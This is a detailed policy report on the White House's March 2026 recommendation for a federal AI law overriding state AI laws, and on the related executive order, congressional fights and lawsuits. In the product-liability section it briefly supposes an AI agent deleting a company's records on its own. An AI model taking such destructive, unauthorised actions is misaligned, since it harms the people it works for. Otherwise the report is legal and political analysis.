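# The Sacks–Kratsios recommendation for a federal AI law overriding state laws

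## The December 2025 order and how the recommendation was drafted

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page document titled "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations" (the March recommendation). It advised Congress to pass one federal AI law that would displace conflicting state AI laws. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two advisers to President Trump, prepared it as Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 (the December order). The March recommendation contains principles but no bill text. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it binds neither Congress nor the executive branch.

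The underlying dispute is over who should regulate AI in the United States. Congress has passed little AI legislation, while dozens of states have passed their own laws. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* mentions bans on nonconsensual AI-generated nude images, requirements to disclose AI use, checks for algorithmic discrimination and whistleblower protections. Companies that offer the same model nationwide would rather have one set of rules, and their allies call the state laws a patchwork. Many state officials, including Republicans, answer that they are protecting their residents while Congress does nothing.

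### Why the White House needed Congress

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that it overrides certain state laws, or by implication. A federal agency can also preempt state law through its regulations, but only within powers that Congress has given it. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency without such powers "literally has no power to act".

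An executive order is weaker than either. It announces the president's policy and instructs federal officials. The December order therefore could not preempt any state AI law, contrary to some headlines, as Bullock (2025) stressed in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. An order can have more force where Congress has delegated the necessary power to the president, but according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), Congress has delegated no such power over state AI laws. Three days before Trump signed the order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote on X that an executive order can't preempt the states, though Congress could in theory.

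Overriding state AI laws wholesale required an act of Congress. By December 2025, the White House and its allies had already tried twice to get one.

### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt was a moratorium, a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. It passed the House as part of the 2025 budget bill, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, sponsored it in the Senate, where it became a funding condition. States that wanted certain federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure would have to hold back from regulating AI. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of $42 billion, all of the federal broadband grant programme known as BEAD. Bullock read the final drafts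 as endangering only the BEAD money of states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funds.

Opposition came from both parties. Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the measure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. To save it, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. Critics objected that states could still lose the power to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to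 1, after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

That margin probably overstates the hostility to preemption, because senators had little reason to go on record for the compromise once it had collapsed. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed with it. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier.

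Republican leaders made a second attempt in the autumn, looking to include the provision in the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. Sacks led the late push, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules. Lawmakers on the defence committees of both chambers resisted. "Both sides are kind of dug in," said John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on 2 December. The same day Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and said its supporters were looking elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that it never became clear exactly what they had wanted Congress to enact.

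Lawmakers published the defence bill on Sunday 7 December without an AI moratorium. Early the next morning, Trump said he would issue a "ONE RULE" executive order that week, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. He signed it on Thursday 11 December.

### What the order contains

Trump made three complaints against state AI laws in section 1, in the text that the Federal Register (2025) printed:

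- Fifty different regimes make compliance harder, above all for start-ups.
- States increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which, on this view, may force models to give false results.
- Some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

The first complaint has the widest support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with fifty sets of rules. To show the scale of the problem, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. But most bills never become law, and companies only have to comply with those that do. DHInsights' *White House AI plan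 sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts at least 18 states that enacted substantive AI laws. The third complaint has the weakest legal basis. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed to a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork even though they affected farmers in other states.

The rest of the order is a set of instructions:

- Section 2 states the policy in one sentence: the United States is to keep and extend its "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.
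- Under section 3 the Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- Under section 4 the Commerce Secretary has 90 days to publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws.
- Under section 5 the Commerce Department must try to deny the states with those laws their remaining BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, and all agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
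- Under section 6 the head of the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Under section 7 the head of the Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- Section 8 is the request for a legislative recommendation.
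- Section 9 holds the usual legal provisions, among them that nobody gains a right to sue under the order.

Sections 3 to 7 target state laws without Congress, through the courts, federal grants and existing statutes. Section 8 is the only part that aims at a new statute. It directs Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and his assistant for science and technology to jointly propose "a uniform Federal policy framework for AI" that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. Since that policy is the single sentence in section 2, the two officials had a great deal of freedom to decide what counts as a conflict. They also had no deadline, unlike the officials responsible for sections 3, 4, 5(a) and 7.

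The section does limit them in one respect, by a list of carve-outs, meaning kinds of state law that a preemption proposal leaves standing. The recommendation may not propose to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, with an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms";
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
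- "other topics as shall be determined".

The last item names neither the topics nor the person who determines them, so the authors could lengthen the list or leave it alone.

It is unclear how much the carve-outs protect, because they restrict only the recommendation. As Bullock observed, nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Sacks gave a verbal assurance at the time: "Kid safety, we're going to protect." But states could present many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety measures. Bullock also thought that by far the most likely outcome was that Congress would not enact the proposal, and read the carve-outs mainly as a sign of what the administration wanted.

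### The two authors

The Special Advisor was David Sacks, usually called the AI and crypto czar. He is a venture capitalist who founded Craft Ventures in 2017, and Trump chose him in December 2024. He served as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may keep private jobs. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) explained that he did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, though conflict-of-interest rules still applied to him. The law limits such service to 130 days in any 365-day period. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) questioned how Sacks counted his days and pointed out that any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit.

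Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sacks had a larger part than Kratsios in the fight over state laws. He led the push on the defence bill and received a consulting role under each of sections 3 to 7.

### From December to March

Trump's supporters were divided before the drafting of the recommendation began. In the week of the signing, populists in his movement took two alternative drafts of the order to the White House, but neither succeeded, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president about preemption. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said he preferred an alternative order that did not bar state laws. Senator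 Josh Hawley of Missouri had called the defence bill provision "terrible", and DeSantis had called it a subsidy to Big Tech. Cruz, who appeared next to Trump at the signing, and the Republican leaders of both chambers were on the other side.

Some objectors did not want heavy regulation. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, agreed about "not overregulating" but said Washington could not take away his right to protect his constituents. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that more than 280 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter in 2025 against any federal ban on state AI rules. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, complained that the White House had passed up a chance to consult its own movement.

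The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, was among the groups that told Sacks and Kratsios early what they hoped to see. It applauded the order, but its support came with conditions. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, it asked for federal action against only the worst state laws and praised Utah and Arkansas for their rules on transparency and child safety. It also wanted Congress to make AI companies publish significant security incidents and their tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, which is much more than a "minimally burdensome" standard has to contain.

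The privacy group EPIC opposed the order the day after Trump signed it. In *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), it complained that Trump had alluded to the risks of AI but offered no remedy except to attack the states that were trying to find one. EPIC wanted a national law to set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. That is incompatible with what section 8 asks for, because a floor would leave companies with fifty state regimes above it.

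Very little about the drafting is public. The known details of the contacts with Congress come from Fox News, which interviewed Kratsios the evening before the release. Sacks and Kratsios had worked with lawmakers "over the past few weeks" and had met the House and Senate leadership. Kratsios specified that this meant the majority leadership, which is Republican in both chambers, and said "we think they'll be excited". He expected support from both parties but mentioned no meeting with Democrats. In the same article, Sacks summarized the themes as protecting children online, shielding communities from higher electricity bills, defending free speech against AI censorship, and spreading the benefits of AI to all Americans.

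The clearest sign of a change of mind is the treatment of children. A draft of the December order that leaked in November did not mention them. The signed order included an exception for child safety, and the March recommendation opens with the subject. CSET suggested that the White House was either acknowledging a cause popular with both parties or using it to soften the preemption. The fate of the Cruz–Blackburn compromise makes the second explanation easy to believe, though both could be true.

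The process took 99 days. It is not publicly known who besides Sacks and Kratsios worked on the text, which companies or advocacy groups they consulted, what the Republican leaders asked them to change, or how they decided which "other topics" to exempt.

Sacks left his post within a week of the release. On 25 March the White House announced the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of outside volunteers, and confirmed Sacks and Kratsios as its co-chairs, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The next day Sacks indicated in a television interview that his time as a special government employee was over, and an administration official confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that he was no longer czar. However, a senior adviser to Trump said in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair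 of tech advisory council* that Sacks would keep the czar's duties alongside his new ones. The first account of his formal status is better supported, since it came from Sacks himself and fits the 130-day limit. His official role after March was therefore the co-chairmanship, which is advisory. He remained influential, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar, as reported by Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

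## What the March 2026 recommendation says

The March recommendation, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), consists of a title page and three pages of text. It has seven parts and 27 bullet points, most of which begin "Congress should", plus six sub-points in part VII. It has no bill text, and therefore no definitions, penalties, dates or enforcement agency.

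Part VII covers preemption. The first six parts describe the federal policies Congress would adopt alongside it, so they give some idea of what AI companies would still have to do without the state laws.

### Parts I to VI

Under part I, Congress would require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. A parent's attestation could be enough for the age check. Parents would get tools to manage privacy, screen time and content. The White House warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability". According to *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it is unclear whether "child" means anyone under 18 or, as in the main federal law on children's online privacy,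 under 13.

Under Part II, new data centres should not raise household electricity bills, federal permits should come faster, police should get more help against AI-enabled scams, and small businesses should get grants and tax incentives to adopt AI. Part II also contains the document's only bullet on frontier models. In Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, Kratsios asked Congress to write into law the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to cover the power costs of their data centres. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that state commissions have traditionally regulated household electricity rates, so even this popular proposal might displace state powers.

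Part III covers copyright. The White House believes that training AI models on copyrighted works is legal, but it wants the courts, not Congress, to decide. It also suggests that Congress "consider" letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies and passing a federal law against unauthorised AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Under part IV, Congress would stop federal agencies from pressuring AI providers to change content for partisan reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the document, saw "apparent hypocrisy" in this part because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

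Part V calls for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and for federal datasets in formats suited to AI training. It opposes any new federal body to regulate AI. Part VI is about job training and research into how AI changes work.

Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, identified the most demanding items for the industry: parental controls, protections for children's privacy and mental health, higher payments for electricity, and coordination with national security agencies. No item requires a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or publish anything about its risks.

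### Part VII, clause by clause

In the opening clause, the White House asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and so create a "minimally burdensome national standard". The text does not define an undue burden or specify whether Congress, a court or an agency would decide what counts as one. A court might weigh a developer's costs against the benefit to residents, or consider only the costs.

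Under a second general test, state laws must not govern areas "better suited to the Federal Government" or run against the national strategy for "global AI dominance". EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) describes the dominance wording as an open instruction to preempt state laws. That seems fair, since almost any rule that slows a company down could count as an obstacle to dominance.

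Three carve-outs follow. States would keep:

- their traditional police powers, meaning their general authority to protect the public, so that "laws of general applicability" would still bind companies that build AI and people who use it (the White House mentions "particular laws to protect children" and laws against fraud and consumer abuses);
- zoning laws that determine the placement of AI infrastructure;
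- rules for the state's own use of AI, whether in procurement or in services such as policing and public education.

The rest of part VII lists three things that states may not do. One is regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Kraus took "development" to mean creating models, as opposed to deploying or using them. But the Cato Institute counted "training, fine-tuning, and deploying models" among the matters for the federal government. The difference is large because many safety rules apply when a company releases a model.

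States also may not "unduly burden" the use of AI for an activity "that would be lawful if performed without AI". The argument is that if a bank clerk may refuse a loan without an impact assessment, a bank that uses AI to make the decision should not need one either. CSET asked whether the clause would reach AI decisions in high-risk areas such as employment and healthcare. Kratsios seems to read it broadly. Kraus reports that he responded to a New York bill on chatbots that practise licensed professions by suggesting that the principle be extended to state laws "banning particular verticals". Nevada and Illinois already forbid chatbots to practise therapy without a licence. Those two laws should survive under the clause's wording, since unlicensed therapy is illegal for humans too, but Kratsios' remark suggests they might not.

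Finally, states may not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a customer uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the state could prosecute the customer but could not fine the developer.

Only the clause on AI use contains the word "unduly"; the other two are outright bans. A state could not defend a law on AI development by showing that it costs companies almost nothing, even though the opening clause suggests that light burdens are acceptable.

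Law firms disagreed about how far the preemption goes. Davis Wright Tremaine thought it "modest" compared with the administration's earlier positions. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls it "unusually assertive" and a large transfer of authority to Washington. The two firms made different comparisons. Part VII spares more state laws than the 2025 moratorium would have, but it goes well beyond a narrow federal standard for one product or one kind of report.

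### How the carve-outs differ from the December order

Part VII treats the state's own use of AI the same way as section 8 of the December order. Its protections for child safety and data centre infrastructure are narrower than the order's.

The order protected state *AI laws* on child safety, while part VII protects *laws of general applicability*, a legal term that Kraus explained can in some contexts mean laws that apply to a field without targeting it. On this reading, states could still apply a ban on child sexual abuse material to material made with AI, but a child safety law about chatbots would lose its protection. Part I supports this narrow reading because it uses the same term and gives that ban as its example. There is also some evidence for a wider reading: the phrase "particular laws to protect children" could include AI-specific laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine concluded from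 part I that the administration considers child safety an appropriate area for state AI regulation. The recommendation also covers fraud and consumer protection, which section 8 did not name. The carve-out therefore covers more subjects than the order required, but possibly fewer kinds of law.

The order protected state laws on data centres in general, except for permitting reforms. Part VII protects zoning laws that determine "placement". Caps on a data centre's water use, noise limits and duties to report electricity consumption do not concern placement, and Kraus thought the White House might classify them as regulation of AI development. Several states were also considering temporary bans on new data centres, which are hard to classify because a ban decides placement by ruling out every site.

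A state law covered by one wording but not the other would lose its guaranteed protection, and whether it was preempted would depend on the "undue burdens" test.

### Six state rules as test cases

The results below are based on this report's own reading of part VII. Neither the White House nor a court has adopted that reading. The results assume that Congress enacts the clauses as written.

| State rule | Most relevant clause | Result |
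|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (frontier safety disclosure) | No state regulation of AI development | Main duties fall; incident reporting unclear |
| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | "Undue burdens" and the child protection carve-out | Unclear |
| Illinois's HB 3773 (AI in hiring) | AI use that is lawful without AI | Notice unclear; discrimination ban probably survives |
| A general fraud statute | Laws of general applicability | Survives, with one doubtful use |
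| A zoning rule for data centres | Placement of infrastructure | Survives |
| A state procurement rule | The state's own use of AI | Survives |

SB 53 is the law the recommendation would most clearly override. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing risks, including through cybersecurity and built-in safeguards, and much of that work takes place during development. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. Kraus considered this duty less likely to be overridden because it concerns deployed models, but the recommendation would cover it too if "development" includes deployment, as the Cato Institute's list implies. The law's whistleblower protections, which The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* mentions, are also in doubt because they resemble ordinary employment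 law but apply only to AI developers.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI when users might think otherwise, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take extra precautions with minors. The December order would have protected at least the provisions for minors. The law is more vulnerable under part VII because it singles out AI. It does not regulate development, so whether it survives depends mostly on whether its burden is "undue". Davis Wright Tremaine raised the same doubt about California's disclosure rule, asking whether it is an undue burden to make businesses disclose a chatbot when they may lawfully talk to customers without AI. Congress might also replace part of SB 243 with its own rule, since part I calls for federal protections against self-harm.

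Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and it bars them from using AI in a way that discriminates against protected groups. The notice requirement is a light extra burden on a lawful activity, because employers who rely on human recruiters don't have to give notice. The ban should fall outside the clause, because discrimination in hiring is illegal with or without AI. But the White House is hostile to state rules on algorithmic discrimination, which makes that less certain than the wording suggests.

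A state could still use its fraud statute to prosecute a person who clones a voice to steal money. If it used the same statute against the developer of the voice model, the exception for general laws would conflict with the ban on penalties for a third party's conduct. Part VII has no rule for which provision takes precedence.

The procurement rule would survive even if it were demanding. For example, California could refuse to buy models from developers that do not publish safety tests, and so recover a little of the influence it would lose if SB 53 were overridden. This carve-out is also broader than the one in a near-final draft of Congress' 2025 budget bill, which, according to Kraus, exempted procurement requirements only if they streamlined purchasing in a way that helped AI adoption.

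### Objections and replies

Safety groups objected mainly that the states would lose powers while developers took on no federal safety duty in return. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that preemption "without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans", in a statement published two days after the release (Jones, 2026, *Statement*). The text supports this objection, since its only bullet on frontier models places a duty on national security agencies rather than developers. It asks Congress to ensure that the agencies have the technical capacity to understand the models and make plans for "potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers. CSET inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to bar the states from regulating development and not to regulate it itself.

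*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) reported that some safety advocates wanted protections against out-of-control AI agents and the mass replacement of workers, neither of which the White House had addressed. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, dismissed the White House's job training proposals as "tinkering at the edges".

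Supporters replied that the document was never meant to be a full regulatory code. The Cato Institute described it as a way to divide authority between Washington and the states, and noted that state attorneys general can already use laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against misuse of AI. Kratsios said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026) that innovators need certainty about how they can develop products, and only Congress can provide it. Sacks defended light regulation again in June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He argued that the United States could lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months, if it created "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

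These replies leave a gap, because fraud and consumer laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and a duty to publish safety plans is far lighter than FDA-style approval. Some supporters acknowledge this. In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation calls the document an "immensely reasonable baseline" but regrets that it lacks whistleblower protections and transparency and safety testing requirements for frontier companies. The Foundation urges Congress to set national transparency rules "sooner rather than later".

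EPIC called the recommendations "vague and conceptual" and noted that the carve-outs do not mention state privacy laws or the AI laws that states are passing in response to new risks. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* says that a federal bill would supply common definitions. The free-market think tank expected preemption mostly for "large frontier AI labs and models", with many other state policies left alone. Leaving definitions to a bill is reasonable, but the Cruz–Blackburn compromise of 2025 was a bill provision, and its own use of "undue" had already drawn criticism. Courts will have to define the word if Congress does not.

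The liability limits drew the angriest response. "This is Mad Max for the AI industry," said Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in MacKenzie's press release *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Carson was most disturbed that Congress would both ban state AI laws and avoid new "open-ended" liability for harm to children. The press release goes further than the recommendation's text when it refers to shielding AI companies from liability under state and federal law. The White House did not propose a general immunity, and part VII leaves consumer protection laws in place. R Street had the opposite worry, that open-ended liability would set off an unprecedented wave of lawsuits.

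### Sacks on product liability

In September 2026 Sacks himself argued for product liability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss it. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished but to ask for nothing in return. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his post: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

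Sacks repeated the point in a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) describes in Chinese. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face lawsuits over unsafe ones. He said that safety was their basic obligation and that they should not demand a liability waiver in exchange for it.

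Whether this conflicts with the third-party clause depends on who caused the harm. Product liability, which is largely state law in the United States, makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product. If an AI agent deletes a company's records on its own, no third party has broken the law, so the clause does not apply. The same is true of most claims that a chatbot contributed to its user's suicide. In these cases, Sacks' position is compatible with the March recommendation.

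The third-party clause may conflict with product liability when a criminal misuses a model. Product liability generally covers design defects that cause harm during "foreseeable misuse". Davis Wright Tremaine gave the example of brakes that fail above the speed limit. Speeding is illegal, but the manufacturer knows that people speed and remains liable. By analogy, the victim of a cyberattack could sue a developer whose safeguards were too weak to stop an obvious abuse. The third-party clause may rule out such suits, and developers would then not face product liability for some of the harms that safety advocates fear most.

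Congress could avoid the conflict by reading "penalize" narrowly, so that states could not fine developers but victims could still sue for compensation. It could also create a federal right to sue, which the White House did not propose. Otherwise, Sacks' September argument relies on state liability law that his March recommendation might cut back.

Even full liability might not be enough. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) replied to Sacks that aviation has both liability and regulation and needs both. He had told the Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warned that strict liability, under which a victim need not prove negligence, might not work and could curtail open-source development. Sacks himself called transparency and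 audit standards a good idea in the Bloomberg interview, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. The March recommendation contains no such standards.

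## The dispute with the states

While the administration waited for Congress to act on the March recommendation, it used the other parts of the December order against state AI laws. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination became the main test.

### What the Colorado law required

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe the main duties:

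- Developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This included unintended discrimination, where a system puts a protected group at a disadvantage although nobody meant it to.
- Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried.
- Businesses that used a system had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and notify people when AI played a part in a decision about them.

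The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Colorado's law was the only state AI law that Trump named in the December order, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* pointed out. He objected to its rule on unintended discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves fewer applicants from one group because their average income is lower. The administration considers the model's output true, and believes a lender who adjusts it to even out the approval rates makes it false. The opposing view is that a model trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination, so its output may already be inaccurate.

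The law was also unpopular with Colorado's own leaders. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with "reservations" about its effect on competition, according to News From The States. In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. xAI (2026) later cited this request in its complaint. In August 2025, Weiser called the law "really problematic", according to Rocky Mountain Voice. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 but did not fix it. On 17 March 2026, three days before the White House published the March recommendation, the governor's working group released a draft to repeal and replace the Colorado law.

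### The lawsuit and the pause

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in federal court on 9 April. It claimed that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. It took up only the equal protection claim. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the duty to prevent unintended discrimination compels companies to discriminate, because they can meet it only by adjusting their models' outputs according to race or sex. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorises discrimination directly. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the department's Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI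 ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The same day, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case. Weiser said in the motion that he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it (StateScoop, 2026). A magistrate judge agreed to the suspension on 27 April. The order bars Colorado from penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary block while a case continues), according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

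Colorado agreed to the pause in enforcement, and no judge considered whether its law was constitutional. A June commentary from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation therefore overstates the outcome when it counts this as the Task Force's first win and says the court "fully blocked enforcement". It is also unclear whether the Task Force was involved. The Justice Department's announcement on Colorado did not mention it. The Attorney General's memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created the unit with members from the Civil Division and several senior offices. The memo does not name Dhillon's division, though it allows the Attorney General to add others.

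Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). In early October the lawsuit was still open and enforcement still suspended, which suggests the court had not yet ruled on an injunction. The April order allows xAI to amend its complaint after Colorado adopts new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026), so the company can redirect the suit at the replacement law.

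The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the rewrite. The working group's draft came three weeks before xAI sued, and Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original. But the legislature had failed for two years to agree on a fix, and the threat from Washington may have helped it finish.

### Why the department did not argue preemption

The department had no federal AI statute on which to base a preemption claim. The January memo lists three grounds for suing a state: its law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is "otherwise unlawful". The department used the third ground in Colorado. It left out the interstate commerce claim even though xAI had already raised it. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's complaint does not mention the law's effects on other states. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on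 California's pork rules may be one reason the department left out the claim, since the decision weakened such claims.

The equal protection argument suited Colorado's law because the law judged outcomes by protected group and had a diversity exemption. It would be of little use against laws on frontier safety or companion chatbots, which have neither feature. Federal employment law has long made employers liable for some unintended discrimination, so a court that accepted the department's first point would also cast doubt on rules unrelated to AI.

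The choice may have been political as well as legal. Sacks posted on X that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", and a case about "woke" AI was an attractive place for the administration to start. Without a new statute, the department has to find a separate constitutional flaw in each state law. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in the WLF commentary that the department would face long, complex cases against one law at a time and would find it harder to sue without a private plaintiff like xAI. If Congress enacted part VII of the March recommendation, the department would only have to show that a state law fell within the preempted area.

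A second case, over a Minnesota law, was less comfortable for the administration. The law banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, relying only on the First Amendment. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August. Yet in June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Minnesota's ban is not specifically a child safety law, but it is hard to argue that it protects neither consumers nor children.

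The judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. The company appealed the same day. Another federal judge had earlier refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI had appealed that ruling too. The company had obtained a pause in Colorado, but from an attorney general who disliked the law himself.

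### The Commerce list, the FTC statement and broadband money

The Justice Department set up its Task Force on time. Three other measures were due on 11 March, and the agencies completed none of them by then.

The Commerce Department missed the deadline for publishing its list of "onerous" state AI laws, though some websites wrongly state that it published the list on time. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that the list had not come out, and WLF still described it as unpublished on 22 June. It is unclear whether Commerce has released one since. The delay held up the Federal Communications Commission, which has 90 days from the list's publication to open its proceeding on a federal disclosure standard.

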